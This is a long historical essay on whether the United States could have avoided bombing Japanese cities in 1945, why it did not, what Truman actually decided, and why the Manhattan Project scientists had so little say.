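Officials' first worry about a demonstration was that the bomb might be a dud. This was reasonable on 31 May, when nobody had tested either design. The concern was much weaker after 16 July, when the plutonium bomb worked in New Mexico. The Army was also confident enough in the uranium bomb to drop it on Hiroshima without a full-scale test, as Groves had planned. A dud would have been more embarrassing in front of invited observers than over a city, but the Army could have avoided that embarrassment by exploding a bomb near Japan and explaining it only afterwards.

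Japanese fighters could have shot down the plane only if the demonstration took place in or near Japan, and they would have had a much better chance if the Americans announced the time and place. A demonstration in an American desert or on an American-held Pacific island would have been safe from them, but Japanese observers would have had to travel through enemy territory, return home and persuade their generals. An unannounced demonstration near Tokyo would have avoided that problem, and the bomber would have run about the same risk as the planes that attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

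The same distinction applies to Byrnes's fear that the Japanese would move American prisoners to the site. They could do so only if they knew where the site was and controlled it. His fear is therefore a better objection to Marshall's suggestion of naming a city in advance than to a demonstration. Bard's memorandum did not say whether the warning should name a target.

The objection that a demonstration would lose the bomb's shock value is harder to answer. Von Hippel and Yoshida worked out what people in Tokyo might have seen. Tokyo Bay is about 15 kilometres across, so a bomb could have exploded high over its centre without damaging the land, though it might have hit some boats. At night, the fireball of a 20,000-ton explosion would have been extremely bright, but its light would have peaked after about 1.5 seconds and fallen to a tenth of its peak by about eight seconds. Few officials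 would have happened to be looking, those who were might have been blinded, and nothing would have remained for sceptics to inspect.

Von Hippel and Yoshida think a forest would have been better. Wooded mountains lay within 50 kilometres of Tokyo, close enough for people in the city to see the flash. The explosion would have burned and flattened trees over an area about three kilometres in diameter, and the generals could have gone to look. Hiroshima was about 700 kilometres from Tokyo and Nagasaki about 950. They say that bombing a forest near the capital might "possibly" have affected the leadership at least as much as destroying two distant cities.

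But felled trees would not have shown what the bomb did to people and buildings. According to the National Security Archive, Oppenheimer favoured a "Real Target of Built-up Structures" because he wanted to make a spectacular impression on Japan. Even after Hiroshima, the Japanese army reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion might have come from a conventional bomb, and the military advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. Officers could have explained away the destruction of a forest in the same way.

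Losing surprise would have mattered only to people who wanted to win by surprise, and the next bomb would have been just as destructive. The Army would have lost some psychological effect and given Japan time to prepare. Japan might have moved people out of cities, which would have saved lives if the attack went ahead.

### How much time one bomb would have cost

The objection that the United States had too few bombs can be checked against the schedule officials were using. On 23 July, Harrison (1945), in *Department of the Army Files*, cabled Stimson at Potsdam in code. He saw some chance of an attack on 1–3 August and a good chance on 4–5 August, and thought one almost certain before 10 August. Stimson (1945) recorded in his diary that he replied asking for later dates.

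Harrison answered, in a cable Wellerstein quotes, that the first bomb of the "tested type" should reach the Pacific base about 6 August and the second about 24 August. Possibly three more would follow in September, and the rate would rise to seven or more in December. This schedule covered only the plutonium bomb, the type that had been tested. The Army also had a uranium bomb that would be ready at nearly the same time, so officials could expect two bombs in early August.

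| Bomb | Expected date | What happened | If the Army had demonstrated the first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb | Early August | Hiroshima, 6 August | Demonstration |
| First plutonium bomb after the test | About 6 August | Nagasaki, 9 August | Available for a first attack |
| Next plutonium bomb | About 24 August | Not used | Available for a second attack |
| Later plutonium bombs | Possibly three in September | Not used | Available for further attacks |

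If the Army had exploded the uranium bomb over a forest on 6 August, it could still have attacked a city a few days later. The second attack on a city would have been delayed by about fifteen days, from 9 August to about 24 August. Production then moved faster than planned, and on 10 August Groves (1945) reported in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that the next bomb might be ready by 17 or 18 August, which would have cut the delay to eight or nine days. At the September rate of three bombs a month, having one fewer bomb would have delayed each later attack by about ten days.

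A serious demonstration would also have needed a pause for the Japanese to investigate and debate what to do. If Truman had allowed two weeks, the first attack could have taken place around 20 August, with one bomb certainly available and another either ready or due within days. The invasion of Kyushu would still have been more than two months away.

The Army might even have used a delay to make more bombs. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) wrote that a design using both uranium and plutonium could slightly increase the number of bombs available by mid-October. Changing designs would first set production back by ten days, which the project could make up in about a month, but a decision before 1 August would probably avoid the setback. Groves preferred to see what the existing bombs did first. The limited supply of bombs was therefore a reason against carrying out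 two attacks three days apart after a demonstration, but it did not prevent a demonstration.

### What Japan's leaders did in August

To end the war, a demonstration would have had to persuade the Japanese government to surrender, and records from Tokyo suggest that this was hard to do. After hearing about Hiroshima, the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, concluded that Japan should accept the Potsdam Declaration. He could not persuade the cabinet, and the army wanted to wait until it knew what had happened. The emperor agreed with Togo that ending the war early was the top priority, though he was willing to seek better terms if that did not delay peace. Togo and the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, then arranged for the Supreme War Council to meet on 9 August.

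So Hiroshima had some effect before anything else happened. But the diary of Admiral Sokichi Takagi, who was secretly looking for a way to end the war, suggests that hardliners were still in charge on 8 August. Suzuki was talking about fighting on and warning that junior commanders might disobey an order to surrender.

The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria just after midnight on 9 August, and the Americans bombed Nagasaki later that morning. Japan's leaders still disagreed, and some wanted at least four conditions for surrender, including no occupation and the right of Japanese forces to disarm themselves. Late that night, members of the peace faction got the emperor to break the deadlock at a conference in the palace bomb shelter. General Korechika Anami, the army minister, hinted at civil war. The emperor chose to accept the Potsdam Declaration on one condition, that it did not affect his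 prerogatives as a sovereign ruler.

The American reply said that the emperor would be subject to the Allied supreme commander, and the cabinet split again on 13 August. The next morning the emperor told his ministers that continuing the war would reduce the nation "to ashes" and asked them to accept. That night, army officers tried to seize the palace and the recording of his surrender speech. If they had succeeded, Japan might have kept fighting even after the bombs, the Soviet attack and the emperor's two interventions.

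Historians disagree about which event mattered most, as Burr sets out. Sadao Asada emphasises the shock of the atomic bombs. Togo's reaction to Hiroshima supports him, because it came before the Soviet attack. Richard Frank also calls the Soviet intervention "significant but not decisive". Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who used Soviet as well as Japanese and American archives, argues that the two bombs were not enough to change Japanese diplomacy, but the Soviet invasion was. He can point out that after Hiroshima the government was still waiting for Moscow to answer its request for mediation, and that only the invasion ended that hope.

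These events came too close together to separate their effects with confidence. On 12 August, the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, told Takagi that both the bomb and the Soviet declaration of war were making it easier to surrender. But on either Asada's view or Hasegawa's, a demonstration alone was unlikely to have worked. If the bombs were decisive, it was probably because of the destruction that a demonstration would have avoided, and if the Soviet attack was decisive, a demonstration would not have replaced it.

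If the peace faction needed only an event that would let the emperor intervene, an explosion within sight of his palace might have been enough. But the emperor did not overrule his ministers immediately after Hiroshima, and it is hard to see why an explosion that killed nobody would have made him act sooner.

The same evidence somewhat supports the case for a longer pause after Hiroshima. Togo and Suzuki had arranged the council meeting before the second bomb fell. Wellerstein argues that three days gave Japan's leaders barely enough time to confirm what kind of bomb had hit Hiroshima, let alone decide how to respond. Bernstein and the historian Martin Sherwin think that Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring about surrender, and that tighter control from Washington could have prevented the attack on Nagasaki. Robert James Maddox replies that the second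 bomb stopped hardliners from explaining away the first. He may be right about its effect on some of them, but the Army could have waited another week and still used the bomb.

### Would a promise about the emperor have been enough?

Many officials thought the emperor's future was the main obstacle to a surrender. On 29 June, McCloy wrote that a promise to preserve the throne might cause trouble at home, but that the people who knew Japan best saw very little chance of Japan accepting the terms without one. The War Department's Operations Division wanted the Potsdam Declaration to say that the Japanese people could keep their emperor as a constitutional monarch. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)* (1945), the chiefs worried on 18 July that the emperor's most extreme devotees might misunderstand a similar sentence in the draft. They preferred to say that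 the Japanese could choose their own form of government. The published declaration did not mention the emperor.

Alperovitz argues that American officials recognised a two-step route to peace: they would soften the surrender terms, and the Soviet Union would declare war. His best evidence comes from intercepted Japanese cables. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, urged his government to accept defeat on the single condition that the imperial house survived. Alperovitz argues that if the American government had offered that condition, Japan's peace faction could have used it to press for surrender when the Soviet attack came.

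But Togo rejected Sato's advice. He said the emperor was not seeking mediation for "anything like unconditional surrender", and on 2 August he told Sato that it was difficult to decide on concrete terms all at once. Frank, Bernstein and Hasegawa read the late July cables as evidence that Japan was far from ready to surrender. Frank also points to an Allied intelligence estimate that the Japanese army would want terms allowing the military to rise again, which no Allied government could accept.

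Japan's surrender offer of 10 August is further evidence that a settlement would not have been easy. After two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, the emperor still asked to keep powers that Hasegawa considers incompatible with a constitutional monarchy. Herbert Bix, a biographer of Hirohito, thinks a clearer promise in July would "probably not" have brought surrender. Yet Hasegawa thinks that even on 10 August, an explicit offer of constitutional monarchy would have weakened the military faction and might have ended the war on 11 or 12 August. A promise might therefore have shortened the war by a few days, but not ended it in July.

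J. Samuel Walker, another historian of the decision, explains that officials did not rely on Alperovitz's two steps because they were far from certain that a Soviet attack would force Japan to surrender, and because some shared General Lincoln's worry about softer terms. In June, the Joint Chiefs wrote that Soviet entry might be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation", but perhaps only together with an American landing. They expected Soviet entry to help, without claiming that it would make both the bomb and the invasion unnecessary.

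Waiting to see the effect of a Soviet attack on Japan would not have taken long. Stalin had told Truman that he would attack around 15 August, nine days after the Hiroshima bombing. By then the Americans would probably have had two bombs ready and a third nearly finished. However, waiting would have given the Soviet Union a larger part in Japan's defeat, and by late July some American officials were having second thoughts about the territory and other concessions they had promised Stalin.

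### A military target, or a longer siege

A first strike on a military base would have avoided the main weakness of a demonstration, since the Japanese army would have seen what the bomb did to something it valued. The fleet base at Truk, which officials had considered in 1943, no longer mattered by 1945, but Wellerstein thinks the bomb could have been used on other targets with fewer civilian deaths. The U.S. Army could have attacked a city later if the first strike did not work. As the Target Committee feared, however, the bomb might have missed a small target and been wasted on open ground. Like a demonstration, a strike on a base also might not have ended the war. If the bombing of Hiroshima, which contained a major army headquarters, did not persuade the Japanese army to surrender, the loss of a naval base might not have either.

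A siege without atomic bombs would also have killed many civilians. Rauchway argues in *Oppenheimer omnibus* that the likely alternative to the atomic bombs was continued firebombing and strafing, with no clear date for surrender. The March raid on Tokyo alone killed about 90,000 people. Japan had little food left, and hunger from a blockade would have affected civilians before the army.

It also might not have avoided an invasion. On 18 June the Joint Chiefs told Truman that they needed to take Kyushu both to blockade Japan effectively and to land near Tokyo later. James Forrestal, the secretary of the Navy, agreed that even a siege of a year or eighteen months would require it. But by early August, Japan had sent so many troops to Kyushu that, according to Frank and Bernstein, American planners were reconsidering the landing. So even if the bomb had not been used, an invasion may have been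 less certain than the bomb's defenders or critics have assumed.

### Was it worth trying?

An option can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Burr gives at least 70,000 immediate deaths at Hiroshima and 39,000 at Nagasaki, or 109,000 in total. Suppose that a demonstration had a probability *p* of ending the war and that, if it failed, the Army would bomb the same cities after a delay. If *L* is the number of additional lives lost because of the delay, trying a demonstration would save lives on average when:

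*p* × 109,000 > *L*

A demonstration would need only about a 5 per cent chance of success if the delay led to 5,000 deaths, but about 46 per cent if it led to 50,000. Both figures for *L* are invented, and the real one is very hard to estimate. In June, MacArthur expected the months before the invasion to involve "practically no losses in ground troops". But American airmen were still dying, as were prisoners, Japanese civilians in the fire raids and people in Japanese-occupied Asia. A short delay might have led to few American deaths but many others.

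The calculation also gives every life equal weight, whereas Wellerstein notes that American officials valued the lives of Japanese civilians below those of American soldiers, as governments at war usually do. An official who counted only American lives would have seen little benefit in sparing Hiroshima and a serious drawback in even a small delay. The calculation also leaves out the benefit Franck's committee cared about most, a better chance of preventing an arms race. However, von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that even a demonstration and an offer of international control would have overcome Stalin's suspicion.

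The promise about the emperor was easier to justify. It would not have used up a bomb or delayed one, and Wellerstein argues that adding a sentence to the Potsdam Declaration would not have changed the military schedule. Its main drawbacks were political. Colonel Fahey, on McCloy's staff, argued against softening the terms, and Truman told his advisers on 18 June that he did not feel he could change public opinion on unconditional surrender.

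Senior officials accepted that a warning might be worth giving even if it failed. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Committee of Three* (McCloy, 1945) records Stimson, Forrestal and Grew discussing a warning to Japan on 26 June, the day before Bard wrote his memorandum. They were not sure it would bring surrender, but thought that "no harm would result from trying". They reasoned that if Japan refused, Americans might become more willing to finish the war. The warning they were drafting became the Potsdam Declaration, which threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb. Bard made much the same argument for a warning that told Japan about the bomb, but officials never tried one.

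## What did Truman decide?

Truman seems never to have held a meeting about whether to use the atomic bomb. He inherited a plan to use it and let the plan go ahead. He intervened twice, in July to back Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto and on 10 August to stop further atomic attacks. Different officials settled the targets, the surrender terms and the timing over about three months, so scientists who wanted to prevent the bombings had no single decision to change.

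### A choice or an assumption?

Burr shows that historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made "a real decision" by choosing among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein replies that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans".

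Groves's account is close to Norris's. In an interview from about 1963, which Wellerstein reproduces, Groves said that recent writers seemed to expect a formal paper in which the president ordered a bombing. "That is not the way it was done," he said. Wellerstein warns that Groves's recollections are self-justifying, and this account, in which Truman merely didn't interfere, makes Groves the central figure. But no one has found a formal paper in which Truman ordered a bombing.

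Truman's accounts are inconsistent. In a draft speech for a press dinner in December 1945, he wrote that he and Stimson had "weighed that decision most prayerfully" at Potsdam. The two are known to have discussed which city to spare and when the bombs would be ready, so he may have been remembering those conversations. History News Network quotes a later statement in which he said he "never had any doubt" that the bomb should be used and had never heard the slightest suggestion to the contrary. If that statement is accurate, none of the scientists' objections had reached him.

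Alperovitz and Sherwin have a better case on how Truman combined the bomb with diplomacy. On 21 May Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay his meeting with Stalin and Churchill until July, when the project would have tested a bomb. Alperovitz treats this as evidence of atomic diplomacy, though other historians deny that Truman chose the date to intimidate the Soviets. On 24 July Stimson showed the latest bomb schedule to Truman, who was "highly delighted" and said it gave him his cue for the Potsdam Declaration.

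He also made a real choice about the declaration's terms. Stimson asked him that day to keep wording that would reassure the Japanese about their dynasty. Truman declined, but said he could convey the reassurance later through diplomatic channels. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that Truman knew Japan would refuse without such a promise, and needed the refusal to justify using the bomb. Truman did write in his diary on 25 July that he was sure the Japanese would not surrender, which shows that he expected a refusal but not that he wanted one.

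Bernstein and Norris are probably right that Truman took the bomb's use for granted, but he did decide what terms Japan would have to accept to avoid the bomb. Szilard's petition addressed that decision by asking for detailed terms, but Truman settled the terms at Potsdam while the petition was still on its way to Groves.

### The order of 25 July

The Air Force's commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for atomic attacks on cities without formal authority, so they asked Marshall, who was at Potsdam, for it. On 22 July he told his deputy in Washington, General Thomas Handy, to prepare a written order to use the bomb. Groves wrote the draft, and Handy cabled it to Potsdam on 24 July. The next day Marshall replied that Stimson had approved it, and Handy signed the order to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific.

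Under the order, the first bomb was to be dropped on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. Further bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The order therefore authorised every later attack too, without anyone having to ask Truman again.

Commanders in the Pacific made the remaining decisions based on the weather and the state of the bombs. Cables from Tinian in early August show that bad weather delayed the first mission. On 9 August the primary target was Kokura, which had a large arsenal, but the crew ran into problems there and flew on to Nagasaki. The crew made that decision in flight, when scientists had no practical way to influence it.

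Most historians assume that Truman saw the order before Handy signed it, but Wellerstein said in an interview (Thomas 2026, *Q&A*) that he had found no contemporary evidence of this. He thinks Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have expected Truman to want or need to see it. Truman may still have taken part in the decision, since he was at Potsdam with both men and somebody could have told him about the order in conversation. Either way, he knew that an attack was coming and could have cancelled it.

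### How Stimson saved Kyoto

The order did not list Kyoto, although the Target Committee had made it the first choice in May. By the planners' standards it was an excellent target. A data sheet of 2 July listed factories converted to war production and a new plant that could make an estimated 400 aircraft engines a month. The Army had prepared a map circling the proposed aiming point, a railway roundhouse.

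On 30 May Stimson asked Groves which cities were on the list. Groves later recalled that Stimson called himself the "kingpin" in this matter and said bluntly that he did not want Kyoto bombed because it was the former capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Two days later Stimson told General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, not to bomb the city without his permission.

Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind about bombing Kyoto. Stimson finally took the matter to Truman at Potsdam, and on 24 July he gave Truman his reasons again. According to his diary, he argued that the "bitterness" from such a "wanton act" might make it impossible to reconcile the Japanese to the Americans rather than the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. In his 1963 interview Groves said that Kyoto ought to put up a statue of Stimson for saving it, but he still regarded what Stimson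 had done as "interference".

*Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (Wellerstein, 2023) rejects the popular story that Stimson protected Kyoto because he had spent his honeymoon there. The strategic reason in Stimson's diary is better evidence of his motive, but it is also the sort of reason most likely to persuade Truman, who was negotiating with Stalin. Stimson may have had moral reasons that he thought would be less persuasive.

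Stimson succeeded in sparing Kyoto partly because Groves worked for him. Stimson could find out which cities the planners had chosen, forbid them to attack Kyoto, and go to the president when they persisted. The dissenters in Chicago did not know that Kyoto was on the list, though Oppenheimer and the other scientists at the Target Committee's May meeting did. The committee had recommended Kyoto as a target.

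Stimson was also asking for much less than the scientists were. Planners could replace Kyoto without delaying the attack or giving up surprise, and they added Nagasaki in its place. His intervention saved Kyoto but did not reduce the number of cities attacked. He was less successful in limiting the conventional bombing of Japan. He had been promised precision attacks, but on 1 June Arnold told him that Japanese industry was too scattered among workers' homes for that, and the fire raids continued.

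### Did Truman know the target was a city?

The talk about Kyoto may have misled Truman. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not at women and children. He said they could not drop it on "the old Capitol or the new" (Kyoto or Tokyo), and that the target would be "a purely military one". The order Handy signed the same day named four cities, all full of civilians.

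In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Harper, December 2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman believed what he wrote. In his account, Stimson exaggerated how different Kyoto was from Hiroshima in order to save Kyoto, and Truman concluded that he had chosen a military base over a city. Ross explains in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) that, on this view, Truman was not knowingly lying when he announced that the first bomb had fallen on "a military base".

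Wellerstein also points to a sample announcement that officials gave Truman, which named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". Planners were not considering Nagasaki at the time, and Truman would not have realised that it was a city. Stimson's notes of his briefings do not record him telling Truman that the bomb would kill civilians.

But Truman had received other information that pointed towards a city:

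| Date in 1945 | What Truman heard or read | What he could have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Groves's report on two types of bomb | The Army might soon have more than one bomb |
| 1 June | Byrnes's report of the Interim Committee's advice | The target would be a war plant with workers' homes around it |
| 6 June | Stimson's worry that fire raids would leave no "fair background" for the bomb | The bomb needed a large, undamaged target |
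| 21 July | Groves's report on the New Mexico test | One bomb had the force of at least 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT |
| 24 July | Harrison's schedule for bombs of the "tested type" | One bomb would be ready about 6 August and the next about 24 August |
| 24 July | Stimson's case for sparing Kyoto | Kyoto was unlike the remaining targets |

Bernstein and Richard Frank read the diary differently. They think Truman either did not understand the bomb's power or had deceived himself about the targets. The first is hard to believe, because he had received Groves's report on the test four days before he wrote the entry. Self-deception is more plausible. Byrnes had told him about the workers' homes, and the diary shows that he knew what the bomb would do to women and children in a city. But Stimson had given him a way to believe that Hiroshima was different, if he wanted to.

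The two readings are hard to tell apart because Truman would have written down what he believed whether he had misunderstood or deceived himself. Wellerstein's explanation works only if Truman missed or forgot what Byrnes told him. That is possible, since Truman took little part in planning the attacks and, by Groves's account, complained at the April briefing that he didn't like reading papers. But Byrnes had proposed the workers' homes recommendation himself and was with Truman at Potsdam, where he could have corrected the mistake in private. Wellerstein accepts that the record is incomplete and probably omits some conversations about the bomb, but he objects to historians who fill the gaps with whatever makes sense in retrospect.

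Reviewers have mostly found Wellerstein's case persuasive. The book won the 2026 Truman Book Award, and the reviews on his website are all favourable, though he chose them himself. Ross complains that the book moves quickly through 1945 to 1950 and does not trace Truman's influence on later presidents, but he calls the treatment of the bombings rigorous. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA officer, finds the argument about the target strong. He faults Wellerstein for leaving out Warner Schilling's article on the hydrogen bomb, which argued that presidents prefer minimal decisions that keep their options open. Lauder thinks Truman was "deciding without actually choosing" when he assented to the target list.

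Truman therefore probably did not clearly understand in July that he was approving an attack on a city, either because Stimson had misled him or because he preferred not to think about it. If so, the scientists could have told him something important. But Szilard had cut the line about annihilating cities from his petition and had no reason to think the president needed to be told.

### The halt on 10 August

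Truman got a clearer picture of the scale of the destruction at Hiroshima when he met Stimson on the morning of 8 August. Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" that it placed on him. About eleven hours later, an American crew bombed Nagasaki.

According to Ross, Wellerstein thinks that the second attack surprised Truman. Harrison's schedule left out the uranium bomb, which could have led Truman to think that only one bomb would be ready in early August. Groves had described both types to him in April, but he may not have remembered this three months later. On 9 August, after the second bomb had fallen, Truman wrote to Senator Richard Russell that he regretted the necessity of "wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was "absolutely necessary". The letter makes more sense if he thought he would decide on each attack, but it does not show what he had known beforehand.

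On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that the next plutonium bomb would be ready ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Bernstein takes the remark as a belated recognition that the target had not been purely military. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, although he had been hurrying to get the next bomb ready.

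Truman may have had a diplomatic reason too. Japan had just offered to surrender on one condition, and the cabinet was meeting to discuss the offer. Another atomic attack could have disrupted the negotiations. He did not stop the conventional air raids, which also killed children and grew heavier over the next few days. Still, the best available explanation for what he told the cabinet is that the number of dead had shaken him.

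The halt may not have saved a city, because the next bomb would not have been ready until about 17 August and Japan accepted the Allied terms on the 14th. It mattered more because it changed who controlled the weapon. The July order had let the Army drop bombs as they became ready, but now the Army needed Truman's permission for each one. Planners kept working in case he gave it. On 13 August General John Hull and one of Groves's officers discussed saving the bombs to support an invasion instead of using them on more cities.

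Truman could stop the attacks by instructing Marshall, without having to persuade Groves or the Interim Committee. He also knew by then what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. In July the scientists could have warned him about civilian deaths, although even Oppenheimer had greatly underestimated them. But they had no reliable way to reach him and no authority to halt an attack.

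## Why did the scientists have so little say?

The scientists had little say mainly because Stimson, Byrnes and Truman did not want what they proposed, and because those who most opposed the attack had no way to put pressure on officials who ignored them. Other possible explanations are that the scientists spoke too late, that secrecy and the chain of command blocked them, that they disagreed with one another, that some conceded the bomb's use was outside their competence, and that they relied on individuals such as Roosevelt, who died before the bomb was used. All of these obstacles were real. We can judge how much each one mattered by asking whether removing it alone would have led the government to warn Japan, demonstrate the bomb, change the target or speak candidly to Stalin.

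### If Truman had read the petition

The best evidence that the chain of command mattered is Szilard's petition, which Groves held for a week and Stimson's office then filed away. But the rule that scientists should keep out of policy was older than Groves's control of the project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Bush told Roosevelt in 1941 that British scientists advised their government on using the weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists should not, and Bush then told them not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Secrecy also reduced the number of possible protesters. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that many people on the project could not have signed the petition because they did not know they were making a bomb.

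Somebody could still have got the petition to Truman. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, later gave the president's absence as one reason for not forwarding it. But Arneson himself flew to Potsdam at the end of the conference with a draft press statement about the bomb, as he told Niel Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*. If Groves had passed the petition on as soon as he received it, Arneson could have carried it in the same envelope. He handed the envelope to one of Truman's aides and told him to make sure that Byrnes knew about it, so Byrnes would probably have seen the petition too. (Ord writes that the petition failed because it went through Byrnes, but the surviving papers show that it went through Groves.)

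By then the Potsdam Declaration had settled the surrender terms, so the petition would have been too late to change them.

If a courier had taken the petition straight from Chicago on 19 July, Truman could have read it a few days before the Potsdam Declaration, while the surrender terms were still open. But on 24 July he refused to add a reassurance about the emperor when Stimson asked him in person, and seventy scientists he had never met were unlikely to do better. The petition also made only a moral case, although Szilard himself thought that Truman might well decide largely on "considerations of expediency".

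The petition might have helped in a different way if Wellerstein is right that Truman did not realise the target was a city. Compton almost certainly enclosed the earlier draft, and Truman might have read its line about "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Stimson what was in Hiroshima. Truman stopped further atomic attacks within two days of learning what the first bomb had done, so learning beforehand that Hiroshima was a city could have affected him too. But he disliked reading papers, and Nichols had recommended sending these "with the proper comments", which would have told him that the scientists generally supported the plan.

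Delivering the petition would therefore probably not have prevented the attack on Hiroshima. It would have had a slightly better chance of preventing the attack on Nagasaki, because a worried president could have required the Army to ask him before dropping a second bomb.

Secrecy probably did more harm by keeping possible allies apart. Bard, Grew and McCloy were pressing for a warning or better surrender terms in the same weeks as the Chicago scientists, but neither group could work with the other. Szilard was partly responsible for the secrecy. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard's most important role was probably his 1939 campaign to stop physicists from publishing on fission. Physicists began to screen their own papers, and the government gradually turned that practice into military secrecy.

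But lifting secrecy completely would have revealed the bomb to Japan, and no group of dissenters asked for that without conditions. Letting scientists at different laboratories talk freely to one another would have been a smaller change, and they already had some contact. Robert Wilson, a physicist at Los Alamos, travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier. He heard people there discussing a demonstration and was free to mention it when he got back, but he did not hear that they had sent the government a formal proposal.

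### Earlier, or with Roosevelt alive

Most of the protests came after officials had made their plans. Franck's committee finished its report ten days after the Interim Committee had recommended an attack, and Szilard's final petition is dated eight days before the order to bomb. But Bohr, Bush and Conant had warned officials about the weapon's future in 1944 without changing wartime policy. Officials could also still change the plan at a late stage, as Stimson did when he removed Kyoto from the target list. If the Franck Report had arrived in March, Stimson would have had longer to consider it, but he had already received its proposal in outline from Bush and Conant.

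The scientists were also unlucky. Roosevelt died less than four weeks before Szilard's appointment with Eleanor Roosevelt, and Szilard knew nobody close to Truman. Roosevelt's questions to Bush in September 1944 also suggest that he was more undecided about using the bomb than Truman was.

If Roosevelt had lived and given Szilard the Cabinet committee he wanted, the result could have been much the same. Roosevelt had already encouraged another physicist, Niels Bohr, and then agreed with Churchill to have him investigated. The committee would also have resembled the Interim Committee, which recommended using the bomb against Japan.

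Szilard and Bush both depended on Roosevelt but wanted different things from him. Bush wanted a new research organisation. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* describes how he first won support for it in the military, Congress and the administration, then had Harry Hopkins, the president's closest adviser, prepare Roosevelt for their meeting. Bush admitted that critics were right to call this an "end run" around established channels. Afterwards he had staff, money and access to the White House, and he kept his position when Roosevelt died, whereas Szilard and Bohr had only had conversations or appointments.

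### Divided scientists

Officials asked only four working project scientists about using the bomb. These four made up the Scientific Panel, and they supported military use. The Met Lab poll suggested that many of their colleagues disagreed, but the panel had already advised Stimson by then.

Different advice from the panel would probably not have prevented the attack, since Truman already had the Interim Committee's recommendation of 1 June. Even the committee may have had less influence than its notes suggest. Arneson told Johnson that Stimson did not ask its members for their opinion on use, because he thought that was for him and Marshall to discuss with the president. Arneson overstated this, since the committee did make a recommendation. But if he described Stimson's attitude correctly, the panel was advising a committee that Stimson did not think should decide whether to use the bomb.

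Some scientists also weakened their own position by saying that politics was not their business, as the panel did in its last paragraph and Teller did in his reply to Szilard. But Bush and Byrnes already thought so, and a bolder panel might have annoyed Stimson without persuading him. Palladium quotes Szilard's view that political problems "are rarely anywhere as deep as the scientific problems" that physicists had solved, but there is no sign that this confidence helped him in Washington.

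Ord thinks it was a large mistake to shut the scientists out, because they did much of the best thinking about atomic policy. He suggests that the government should have asked them for written advice, while making clear that it might not follow their recommendations. The Franck Report shows what such advice could have offered, including a good estimate of how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. But officials could still have ignored the advice, so Ord's proposal would have done more to improve what they were told than to change what they decided.

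### What officials wanted

When scientists got their way, they were usually helping officials do something the officials already had reason to do. This was true of the 1939 letter, the 1941 British report and the advice to tell Stalin something about the bomb. But a demonstration would have delayed officials and lost them the advantage of surprise.

Rank and access did not help much either. Bush, Conant, Marshall and Bard could all reach Stimson without going through Groves, and each had suggested some kind of demonstration, warning or more limited target.

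The explanation that officials wanted something else can easily become circular, because one can say this whenever someone fails to persuade an official. It needs evidence of what the officials wanted before they heard from the scientists. Some evidence does predate the Franck Report, including Byrnes's warning to Roosevelt about Congress in March 1945 and Stimson's remark in May about a "master card".

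But officials did not all want the same thing, and their wishes are sometimes hard to distinguish from habit. The historian Rotter repeats Robert Wilson's remark that there was "an assumption in the air" that a workable bomb would be used. Officials may never have seriously considered an alternative. Groves's order in November 1945 to destroy Japan's cyclotrons, which were research machines of no use for making a bomb, shows how such a habit could work. When an officer brought Harrison the order, Arneson thought it was a mistake and persuaded Harrison to telephone Bush, but Bush had gone home. Arneson then suggested Oppenheimer, and Harrison replied that if Groves wanted it, "let him have it". Harrison knew how to reach a scientist but let the plan go ahead because checking it was inconvenient. The War Department later apologised.

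Truman and Stimson already had written suggestions to warn Japan or demonstrate the bomb. If they had cared less about speed and surprise, or more about the postwar world, they could have acted on those suggestions without reforming the chain of command.

### Could the scientists have stopped work?

Scientists who could not persuade officials might still have refused to build the bomb. They had used similar power in 1943, when Groves dropped the idea of putting Los Alamos scientists in uniform because too many recruits objected.

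The scientists became even harder to replace in the summer of 1944. Physicists had found that plutonium nuclei split spontaneously at a high rate, which ruled out the simple bomb design, in which a gun fired one piece of plutonium into another. In August Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a much harder method that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards. Wilson recalls in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that he shouted his refusal when Oppenheimer asked him to run one of the new divisions, but he eventually took the job.

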